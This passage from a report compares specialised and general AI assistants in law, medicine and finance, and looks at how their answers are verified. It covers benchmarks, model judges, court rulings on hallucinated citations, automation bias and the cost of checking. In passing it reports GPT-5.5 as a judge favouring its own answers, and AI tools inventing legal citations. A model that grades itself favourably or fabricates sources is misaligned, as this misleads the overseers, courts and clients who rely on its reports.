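| With an agent that has a calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
| With finance rules as well | 94.7% |

Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 94.7%, but 38 of those 42.3 points came from the agent and its tools, and only 4.3 from the rules. Even that small gain is uncertain, because a model judged the answers and the paper does not state the number of questions. Its retrieval scores are consistent with a set of 21 questions, in which case one question would be worth more than 4.3 points.

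The rules themselves seem suitable for verifying answers. Amazon's service formalised more than 80 of them, including the definition of return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. But VERAFI only puts the rules in the model's prompt and instructs the model to check its calculations against them. No solver tests the finished answer, so if the model ignored the rule and divided by year-end assets instead of the average, the mistake could reach the user. A solver given the same rule and the figures from the filing would return Invalid.

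## Specialised tools and general assistants compared

VERAFI became much more accurate even though no solver tested its answers, so a tool built for one field can improve without verifying its answers. Vendors argue that a library of professional sources gives such tools an advantage over general assistants like ChatGPT. In law, a direct comparison found little difference in accuracy. In medicine, two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

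### Legal research

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, from October 2025, compares three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Law firms contributed 200 questions about US law with reference answers, and Vals AI dropped one question because of a mistake in its wording. Lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people scored each response, and a third reviewed every score of zero.

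Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, authoritativeness (the relevance, strength and validity of the cited sources) 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The legal tools scored 78 to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools averaged 6 points higher than ChatGPT for authoritativeness, but at a weight of 40% this adds only 2.4 points to the overall score. The four products scored 74 to 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers.

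Scorers gave each response between zero and three points, so an accuracy score of 80% means an average of 2.4 points, not that four in five answers were right. One product could earn that score with 80% flawless answers and 20% wrong ones, and another with 40% flawless answers and 60% that reached the right conclusion with small errors. The first product would be far more dangerous to rely on.

The lawyers lost many points by being brief. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, they gave the general rule without explaining its exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80 to 100%. The lawyers did better when a question depended on professional context. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised it as a question about securities and scored 100%, but some of the AI products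 answered it as a question about real estate. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and lost by an average of 9 points where the lawyers did better. Those margins would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall instead of 5 to 9, so they should be treated with caution.

Each question in the test included an instruction on where to search, such as "Search California primary law", which made one difficult step easier. An employer who asks about a $40,000 salary may not know that state law matters, and a test that names the state can't show whether the assistant would have considered state law without being told. Even with this help, scores were 14 points lower on average for the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Only ChatGPT did equally well on single-jurisdiction and multi-jurisdiction questions.

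ChatGPT also had better sources than the legal tools on questions that needed the latest information. One question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, from March 2025, listed three states but noted that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July. When Vals AI collected the responses in July, ChatGPT correctly named the two states whose laws were still in force, although it cited only an article. None of the legal tools mentioned Colorado. ChatGPT could search the open web, while legal tools often search only their own databases.

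The scoring also did little to reward abstaining, since a missing response and a wrong one both received zero for accuracy. In eight cases ChatGPT reported that it couldn't find the right documents, but it sometimes answered from memory anyway and earned partial credit. Domain-bounded verification would have withheld those answers. Nobody replied to follow-up questions either, so an assistant would have gained nothing by asking about an office manager's actual duties.

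Vals AI collected the responses in July 2025, and the products have changed since. Vendors could withdraw before publication. The makers of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool, which Magesh and colleagues had tested, did not take part. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

### Two medical studies, two winners

On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer doctors' questions from medical literature, against three general models with web search. The tests used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 500 items from HealthBench, and 100 questions that doctors had put to NYU's internal version of GPT. Twelve clinicians scored the answers to the doctors' questions from 1 to 4 without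 knowing which system had written them.

The scores for the first two tests come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Those for the third come from the revised manuscript, as quoted in Vishwanath and colleagues' *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
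|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overviews | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models scored higher than the clinical tools on every test, though some margins were tiny. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on MedQA. On the doctors' questions, the two clinical tools did about as well as Google's free search summaries.

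Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They compared OpenEvidence's answers to 620 questions doctors had asked it with answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all three with web search. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and chose the better one on five measures, or called them about equal. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

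The table gives each system's win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
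| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence led on all five measures, but many of its wins were narrow. Physicians rated it more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in 40%. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that a physician called "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points. These figures don't measure how often any system was wrong, since both answers in a pair might be right or both might be wrong.

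### Why the results differ

Each study took its real questions from users of one kind of system, and that kind performed better in the study. Doctors probably take different problems to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who runs AI programmes at a research centre and was not involved in the NYU study, says in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. OpenEvidence also tunes its product for its own users, so Feng and colleagues are not very surprised that it did well on those users' questions.

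Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, gave a different reason in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). He said the NYU doctors had asked short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues publish, none of which is longer than a sentence.

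Both studies also used HealthBench and still got conflicting results, so the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored 14 to 25 points lower than the general models on HealthBench. In Feng's study, physicians who compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions preferred OpenEvidence on every measure, by 14 points on accuracy and by 19 to 28 on the other four.

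Timing and access may explain part of that reversal. Vishwanath and colleagues entered every question for the clinical tools by hand in a browser, because those tools had no public API (a way for software to send questions directly). They tested the clinical tools on MedQA and HealthBench in autumn 2025, but the general models in February 2026. Feng's team queried OpenEvidence through an API in June 2026, so OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers in that study came from a version about nine months newer than the one Vishwanath's team tested.

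Browser access may have lowered the clinical tools' scores as well. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated July 2026), an evaluation of medical advice, tested both methods. Products scored lower through the browser in every case that allowed a comparison, although the test dates differed slightly.

The studies also presented answers differently. The NYU clinicians saw each product's answers in their original format and scored their clarity. OpenEvidence got its lowest score, 2.84, for clarity, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. When a reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, the researchers replied that this would hide real differences in usability. Feng's team showed all answers in the same format and didn't ask about clarity, which removed much of this disadvantage.

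Answer length also affected the results. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last on completeness, but when its answer was longer, it won more often than it lost, by 29 points. Feng's physicians may therefore have rewarded detail that the NYU clinicians found hard to follow.

Refusals may have lowered UpToDate's score. It declined 19% of the NYU doctors' questions, while the three general models and OpenEvidence each declined 1 to 3%. If the clinicians gave each refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. In that case, a hospital that wanted a tool to abstain when its sources were inadequate might prefer UpToDate, even though it ranked last.

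### Test questions in the training data

MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a model may have learned their questions and answers in training. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the NYU study compared models trained on the test answers with one whose makers had deliberately left them out. The journal's reviewers had raised the problem before publication, and Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 doctors' questions, which had never been public. The general models did better on those too, so memorised answers can't account for the whole result.

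But a private test is harder for outsiders to check. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the test. Spichak notes that the researchers published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can repeat the analysis, but developers can also train future models on them.

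NOHARM gets around this by publishing some of its cases and keeping the rest private. Wu and colleagues trained two models on the public cases to see how cheating would affect scores. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, and none of the evaluated systems showed that pattern.

A third comparison, NOHARM, uses 100 cases from real consultations in which a general doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants with altered details. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in advance for how much good or harm they would do, with three ratings for each. The researchers then checked which actions each system recommended or left out. According to Palmer, the advice of four clinical tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 5.4% of cases, against 8.9 to 24.6% for general models. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. More than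 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

This study is probably the best evidence that clinical tools have an advantage, at least for advice on managing a patient. Its questions didn't come from either side's customers, it accessed the clinical tools by API, and it scored answers against a predetermined standard. UpToDate was not one of the four tools tested, so the study doesn't overturn the NYU result for it.

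### Interests on each side

OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. The company alleges that the researchers wanted its API to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stands by its results and disclosed relevant interests as the journal and the university required. The team submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, but without the date of the alleged refusal, it is unclear which came first. TechTarget reports that the researchers recommend hospitals develop their own models, so readers have reason to want the team to disclose any such project of its own.

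Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached Feng's group about the second study three days after the NYU paper came out. The company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company. They fixed the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. These steps guard against bias in the analysis, but not in the choice of questions or in who chose to respond. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the respondents were registered users. Non-users also rated OpenEvidence more accurate, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among users, so loyalty to the product explains only part of its lead.

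OpenEvidence could be right about both the study it objected to and the one it helped to run. Several of its criticisms match those of the journal's reviewers. The accusation about motives doesn't strengthen these criticisms, because memorised test questions would distort the scores whoever ran the test.

### When models replace the physicians

The NYU study first used GPT-4.1 to do all the grading for HealthBench, but a reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the test, the judge and one of the leading models being tested. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were also the three general models in the test, so each helped to grade its own answers. The researchers agreed that the clinicians' scores should be their main evidence.

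Feng's study measured how far such judges can be trusted. Feng and colleagues had each general model repeat the physicians' comparisons, with the same pairs of unlabelled answers, and ranked the four systems by each judge's verdicts. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of systems and subtracts the share that two judges put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so the published averages can be converted into pairs, ignoring ties:

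| Judge | Average tau with physicians | Pairs in the same order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| All three models together | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

GPT-5.5 and the combined panel did no better than a random ranking, which would put three of the six pairs in the physicians' order on average. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, but the physicians ranked it last on all five measures. The judges also reported larger gaps between systems than the physicians did.

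The low figures overstate the problem somewhat. Physicians scored Claude and Gemini within a point of each other on accuracy, so a judge that reversed the two made only a small error but was marked wrong on one of its six pairs. The judges also used minimal reasoning, and they generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. Using model judges therefore doesn't by itself explain why OpenEvidence did badly on HealthBench in the NYU study, but it is a good reason to discount GPT-5.2's lead there.

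Model judges can do better with narrower tasks. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had a model decide whether answers met specific criteria, such as applying a particular threshold. The model agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 decisions. It agreed with them less often on whether an answer had applied evidence correctly to the patient, and the physicians also agreed least with one another on those criteria.

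### Right, liked or checkable

Most of these scores measure either accuracy or reader preference, which are separate from each other and from whether readers can check the answer.

| Measure | Study | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Vals AI | Whether the answer is right |
| MedQA score | Vishwanath and colleagues | Whether the answer is right |
| Severe errors | Wu and colleagues | Whether the advice is right and complete enough to be safe |
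| Accuracy and utility preferences | Feng and colleagues | Which answer a specialist believes is better |
| Clarity | Vishwanath and colleagues | Whether the reader likes the presentation |
| Verifiability preference | Feng and colleagues | Which answer looks easier to check |
| Authoritativeness | Vals AI | Whether the sources are relevant and valid |

Authoritativeness is the criterion closest to a test of whether an answer can be checked, because scorers had to consider whether the sources existed, supported the answer and remained good law. But the scoring guide allowed two points out of three for citations that included amended or superseded law. An answer that gave the overtime threshold as $43,888 and cited the 2024 rule should score zero for accuracy but might still get most of the points for authoritativeness.

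A more basic problem with Feng's "verifiability" measure is that, in the main analysis, physicians saw no citations when they judged which answer was easier to verify and which had more authoritative sources. They had only the text of the answers, which might name a guideline. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers also agreed less on verifiability than on any other measure, with a weighted kappa of only 0.09.

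When a separate group of 49 physicians did see citations, OpenEvidence's lead on verifiability rose from 26 to 60 points. That suggests its citations are more useful to doctors than those of general assistants, although the citation style may have revealed which system wrote the answer. Across the study, physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison. In that time they could judge whether the sources looked checkable, but could hardly have read them and compared them with two full answers.

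Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess citation quality. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't test whether the references support the tool's claims, so some claims could still be misgrounded.

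Zhao and colleagues' Chinese-language test comes closer to measuring what a checker needs. It has 1,536 items, and physicians linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a specific version of a source, so the maintainers can find the criteria affected when a guideline changes. Two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, ranked first and second among the ten systems tested.

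All ten systems correctly answered at least 97% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines. On realistic laboratory reports, they earned on average 77% of the points for spotting the relevant information, 37% for applying evidence to the patient, and only 17% for stating the applicable rule and naming its source. The prompts hadn't asked for sources, so the 17% reflects what the systems include without being asked rather than what they can do. Even so, a doctor may receive a correct conclusion without knowing which guideline to check it against.

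None of these comparisons measures how well a tool verifies answers. That would require giving its checker a set of answers whose errors are known, then counting the wrong answers it approves and the correct ones it rejects. A test for payroll tools could mix correct drafts with drafts that cite the annulled $1,128 minimum, omit the duties test or apply the federal figure in Los Angeles. A tool that writes excellent answers could still fail this test by approving the bad drafts.

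Some vendors have started adding their own checks. Palmer reports that in July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which uses a language model to give each response a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. Doximity, a competitor, has specialists review a subset of its AI answers. A grade for the evidence could help a doctor decide how much weight to give a study, but an answer can cite an excellent trial and still misstate the dose it tested.

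## Review by a responsible professional

In regulated fields, the last check on an AI answer usually falls to a professional, such as the doctor who signs a prescription or the lawyer who signs a filing. Specialists like Doximity's might notice a misstated dose that a letter grade wouldn't reveal. But a signature doesn't show that the professional tested the answer, and experiments suggest that even trained reviewers accept many wrong answers.

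### What a professional adds

The checks described so far can't settle whether the office manager's duties qualify, because that requires judgment. Under section 541.200 of the regulations, her main work must be office work directly related to running the business, and must include discretion and independent judgment on significant matters. An employment lawyer knows how courts have distinguished between, say, someone who chooses suppliers and someone who enters their invoices.

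The lawyer can also look for facts that nobody gave the assistant. If the manager describes her last month at work, the lawyer may learn that she mostly answers the phone. The payroll records may show that the company cut her salary during a slow week in August. A checker that compared the draft with the regulations would miss both facts because they appear in neither text.

A professional is also liable. A client who loses money on a bad memo can sue the lawyer, and a regulator can take away the lawyer's licence. This gives the lawyer a strong reason to check the memo, but it isn't evidence that the memo is right, because a lawyer can sign a memo without reading it and the client can't tell whether it was checked.

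### Approval without review

A reviewer tests the claims in an answer against the sources and the facts of the case, and is free to reject it. An approver only authorises its use. Many systems would log both as a name and a time, but the times can show that someone approved answers without reviewing them. If a payroll manager approved 40 answers in an hour, each took 90 seconds on average. Looking up the claims in an answer with twelve of them, at two minutes each, would have taken 24 minutes.

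In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of Justice in England ruled on two cases in which lawyers put false material before a court. In one, the client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done the legal research himself, using public AI tools, search engines and websites. Mountford Chambers, a group of barristers, quotes his solicitor's admission of relying on this research "without independently verifying the authorities". The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for the accuracy of legal research. Al-Haroun presumably believed that his solicitor had reviewed the research, but the solicitor had only approved it.

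### What lawyers must check

The same ruling sets out the duty of lawyers in England and Wales to check legal research done with AI against authoritative sources before using it to advise a client or address a court. The court's examples of such sources are the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI.

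This duty requires lawyers to check each piece of research, even if the tool has scored well on tests. The court justified it partly by stating that free tools such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research. That description is now dated, since the newest models rarely invent sources. But the court also compared the duty with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work, and that comparison applies however good the tool becomes.

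The other case shows what such a check would have caught. A barrister, Sarah Forey, wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to house a homeless applicant who has asked for a review. The Act provides only that the council "may" do so. She also cited a case called *El Gendi*, which does not exist. Its reference number does exist, but belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. A program that only confirmed the number would therefore have passed the citation, while anyone who opened the judgment would have seen the problem at once. (As Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI* points out, the use of AI was only alleged in this case.)

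The penalties depend heavily on what the lawyer knew. A lawyer is in contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, only if they knew the material was false or didn't honestly believe it was true. A careless lawyer may still have to pay costs the other side incurred, and false citations will usually lead to a referral to the regulator. The court warned that public criticism alone would rarely be enough. In Al-Haroun's case, it found no basis for contempt proceedings against the solicitor but referred him to the regulator. It also told managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures to ensure that their lawyers comply, and to expect questions about those measures at future hearings.

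American guidance is more flexible. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is an advisory interpretation of the association's model rules of conduct. Under the opinion, how much checking is necessary depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on some of them and found its summaries accurate. For anything a lawyer submits to a court, the opinion calls for a review of the output itself, including the analysis and citations.

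Some courts have added rules of their own. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A narrow reading of this requirement would allow a brief to cite the 2024 overtime rule accurately without mentioning that a court annulled it, although a lawyer's general duties to the court would not.

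### Medicine, finance and the EU

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises health professionals falls outside that regulation. The statute sets four criteria. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

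To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. Reviewers should be able to identify the sources, for example by the date or version of a clinical guideline.

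A clinician also needs time to review the basis for the software's output. The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have that time. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, if the software meets the other criteria. If the same software predicted a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would treat it as a device that needs oversight.

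The test concerns what the software makes possible, so a product can meet it even if every doctor who uses it accepts every recommendation without reading it. Any duty to read comes from other sources, such as malpractice law and the rules of the profession. The guidance interprets a binding statute but is not binding itself.

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias and being able to override an output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

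These articles don't generally require a person to check each output. The Act's one strict exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law relaxes this for some police and border uses.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), delayed the high-risk obligations for many systems. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, so a compliance guide from 2025 may well be wrong. An assistant that only explains overtime rules probably isn't high-risk, but a system that a company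 uses to decide its employees' terms of work could be.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, issued its current guidance on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The relevant chapter, FINRA's *GenAI*, adds no new rules. Existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. One of them, Rule 3110, requires a reasonably designed system of supervision. The rest of the chapter lists practices firms "may want to consider", such as testing a model's accuracy, logging prompts and outputs, recording which version of the model ran and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors. A firm could follow all of these suggestions while reviewing only a sample of outputs. Other FINRA rules sometimes require more. Rule 2210, for instance, generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve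 advertisements and similar material for retail customers before the firm uses them.

| Source | Legal force | What it covers | Check of each answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde* ruling | Binding in England and Wales | Legal research before professional use | Yes |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | Any AI output a lawyer uses | For court filings; otherwise it depends on the tool and task |
| FDA guidance | Nonbinding reading of a statute | Whether a clinician is able to review the basis | No |
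| EU AI Act | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Design, accuracy and oversight of high-risk systems | No, except for remote biometric identification |
| FINRA chapter | Suggestions based on binding rules | A firm's supervision of its AI tools | No, though other FINRA rules may require one |

A company can therefore comply with the bottom three rows and still give a customer an answer that nobody has checked.

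### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, whom a US appeals court describes as "a French lawyer and data scientist", has kept a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations since April 2023. It had 1,600 cases from 35 countries in June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill AI (2026) reports that it had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database therefore grew by about 42 cases a month until June and by nearly 150 a month after that.

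Some of this growth may come from readers who send in older decisions. The total also leaves out mere accusations and errors that nobody noticed, because *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Most of the listed cases involve fake citations, and the database probably misses many briefs that cite a real case for a point it doesn't support.

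Two rulings from 2026 show who is harmed when nobody checks AI-generated answers. In January, Judge Linda Kevins of the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, warned that such errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, and could harm the reputation of the judges whose names appear on invented opinions. In *United States v. Farris*, false quotations reached the court even though the lawyer had a professional tool, CoCounsel, and staff to run it. An English court would have held him to the same duty as if he had used ChatGPT himself, because he was relying on other people's research.

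### Does a human in the loop make an answer verified?

People often trust an approved answer because a competent person saw it, could have rejected it and would face consequences for a mistake. Al-Haroun's solicitor met all three conditions. A signature supplies only the checker's name and perhaps the date, out of the six details in a verification record. It doesn't show which claims the person checked, what standard and test they used, or how often they miss errors.

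The reviewer's error rate matters even when the review is real. The payroll specialist in the earlier example passed 6 of 50 wrong answers, or 12%. Suppose a machine check passes 20% of wrong answers, and the specialist reviews everything the machine passes. If the specialist still accepts 12% of the wrong answers they see, then 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%, of all wrong answers get through both checks. But if the specialist relaxes after seeing a "Verified" badge on each answer and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, then 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%, get through, which is five times as many even though the documented checks are the same.

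Errors that software misses may also be hard for people to spot, so even a reviewer who ignores the badge could do worse than 12% on the remaining errors. An organisation can find out whether this is true of its reviewers only by testing them on answers that contain known errors and have passed the machine check.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The FDA distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an employer stops paying a receptionist overtime because an AI assistant classified her as exempt. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them, as when a payroll manager never looks into the receptionist's duties because the assistant's answer didn't mention them.

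*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the trial included 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions or ignore them. One group received error-free suggestions. The researchers put serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

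Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that three of the six cases contained errors, and gives the scores:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% |

The simple difference is 11.6 points, while the reported effect was 14 points, presumably after statistical adjustment. Accuracy on the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups scored equally on those cases, the simple difference on the other three was about 23 points.

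Patel describes the result as a reduction "from AI exposure", but both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice. A physician who rejected the wrong suggestions and worked alone would still have lacked the help the other group received, so some of the gap may reflect lost help rather than misplaced trust. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. Patel also concludes that education isn't the problem, but the trial can't show this because every participant had taken the course. It does show that 20 hours of training and complete freedom to ignore the AI did not prevent a large drop, at least in a small group working on invented cases.

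When the reviewer sees the AI's answer also seems to matter. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both physicians and laypeople deferred to an AI recommendation more often if they saw it before forming their own judgment. They deferred particularly strongly when they saw an explanation from the AI first. An assistant that presents its conclusion, reasons and badge together at the top of the screen therefore makes its reviewer more likely to agree. A payroll department could have the specialist write down which facts matter and a provisional answer before opening the draft. That would take longer, and for an easy question it would use up most of the time the assistant saved.

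Reviewers who distrust every answer also cause harm, because they reject correct ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, describes the aim as matching a reviewer's scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. This gets harder as assistants improve. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time, and nothing in the daily work will show whether they are checking the answers. Planting occasional errors would show this, as long as someone removes them before they reach a customer.

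### The cost of checking

Careful review takes time, which is usually what people hoped to save by using AI. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) uses this point to argue against much of the legal profession's enthusiasm for AI. He writes that any gain in efficiency "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output (quoted in Law Journal Newsletters, 2026), so the net value for lawyers will often be negligible. In a shorter piece, the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and expects negligence suits over AI-generated advice. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained mistakes allegedly introduced by AI. Deloitte had to refund part of its fee.

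A simple formula helps to test the idea. If a memo takes H minutes by hand, an AI draft takes D minutes, and the draft has n claims that each take t minutes to check, then

time saved = H − D − n × t

Suppose a memo takes 120 minutes by hand. An AI draft takes 5 minutes and contains 12 claims.

| Minutes to check each claim | Total time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 79 |
| 6 | 77 | 43 |
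| 10 | 125 | −5 |

The break-even point is 115/12, or about 9.6 minutes per claim. Checking that $684 is the current minimum might take two minutes with a link to the right section. Working out whether a court has narrowed an exception could take an hour.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to correct the claims that fail and to think about what the memo omits. If thinking about omissions takes 20 minutes, the saving at 6 minutes a claim falls from 43 minutes to 23. A lawyer who writes the memo without AI needs this step less, because doing the research tends to bring up issues the memo might otherwise omit.

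Yuvaraj is right that checking can cancel the gain, but the stronger claim, that checking time rises in step with the time saved, doesn't follow. Writing time depends on how long and difficult the memo is, while checking time depends on how many claims it contains and how easy the sources are to find. If a memo takes two hours to write but contains only five claims, using AI would still save 65 minutes at 10 minutes of checking per claim.

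Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj's paper offers no new empirical evidence, and argues that lawyers use AI for parts of a file rather than all of it. A firm that finds AI useless for research may still gain from using it elsewhere. Law Journal Newsletters also notes that low-stakes tasks involve little checking and core legal work involves a lot. Above the Law largely agrees with Yuvaraj, arguing that mistakes in law are too serious for anyone to skip the checking. These positions are closer than they sound, because Yuvaraj's case is strongest for the core legal work that Law Journal Newsletters says involves heavy checking.

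In timed work, the law students who used Vincent AI saved time on most tasks, but a few hallucinations remained in their work, so they had not checked everything. The expert who wrote damage reports with HAIMEDA also finished sooner, despite a longer final review. The longer review fits Yuvaraj's prediction that checking takes more time, but the overall saving contradicts the prediction that checking cancels out the time gained, although the comparison was very small.

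Machine checks can save more time. Suppose software runs a support check on the 12 claims and passes eight, and the lawyer examines only the other four, at 10 minutes each. The memo now takes 45 minutes, a saving of 75 minutes. However, some of the passed claims may be wrong. If 3% of claims are wrong, and the software rejects 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, each passed claim has about a 0.7% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error among the eight is about 5%, if the errors are independent. Some businesses would accept that risk for an internal memo. An English lawyer probably couldn't skip those eight claims, since the *Ayinde* ruling puts the duty to check on the lawyer.

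### Utah's acne pilot

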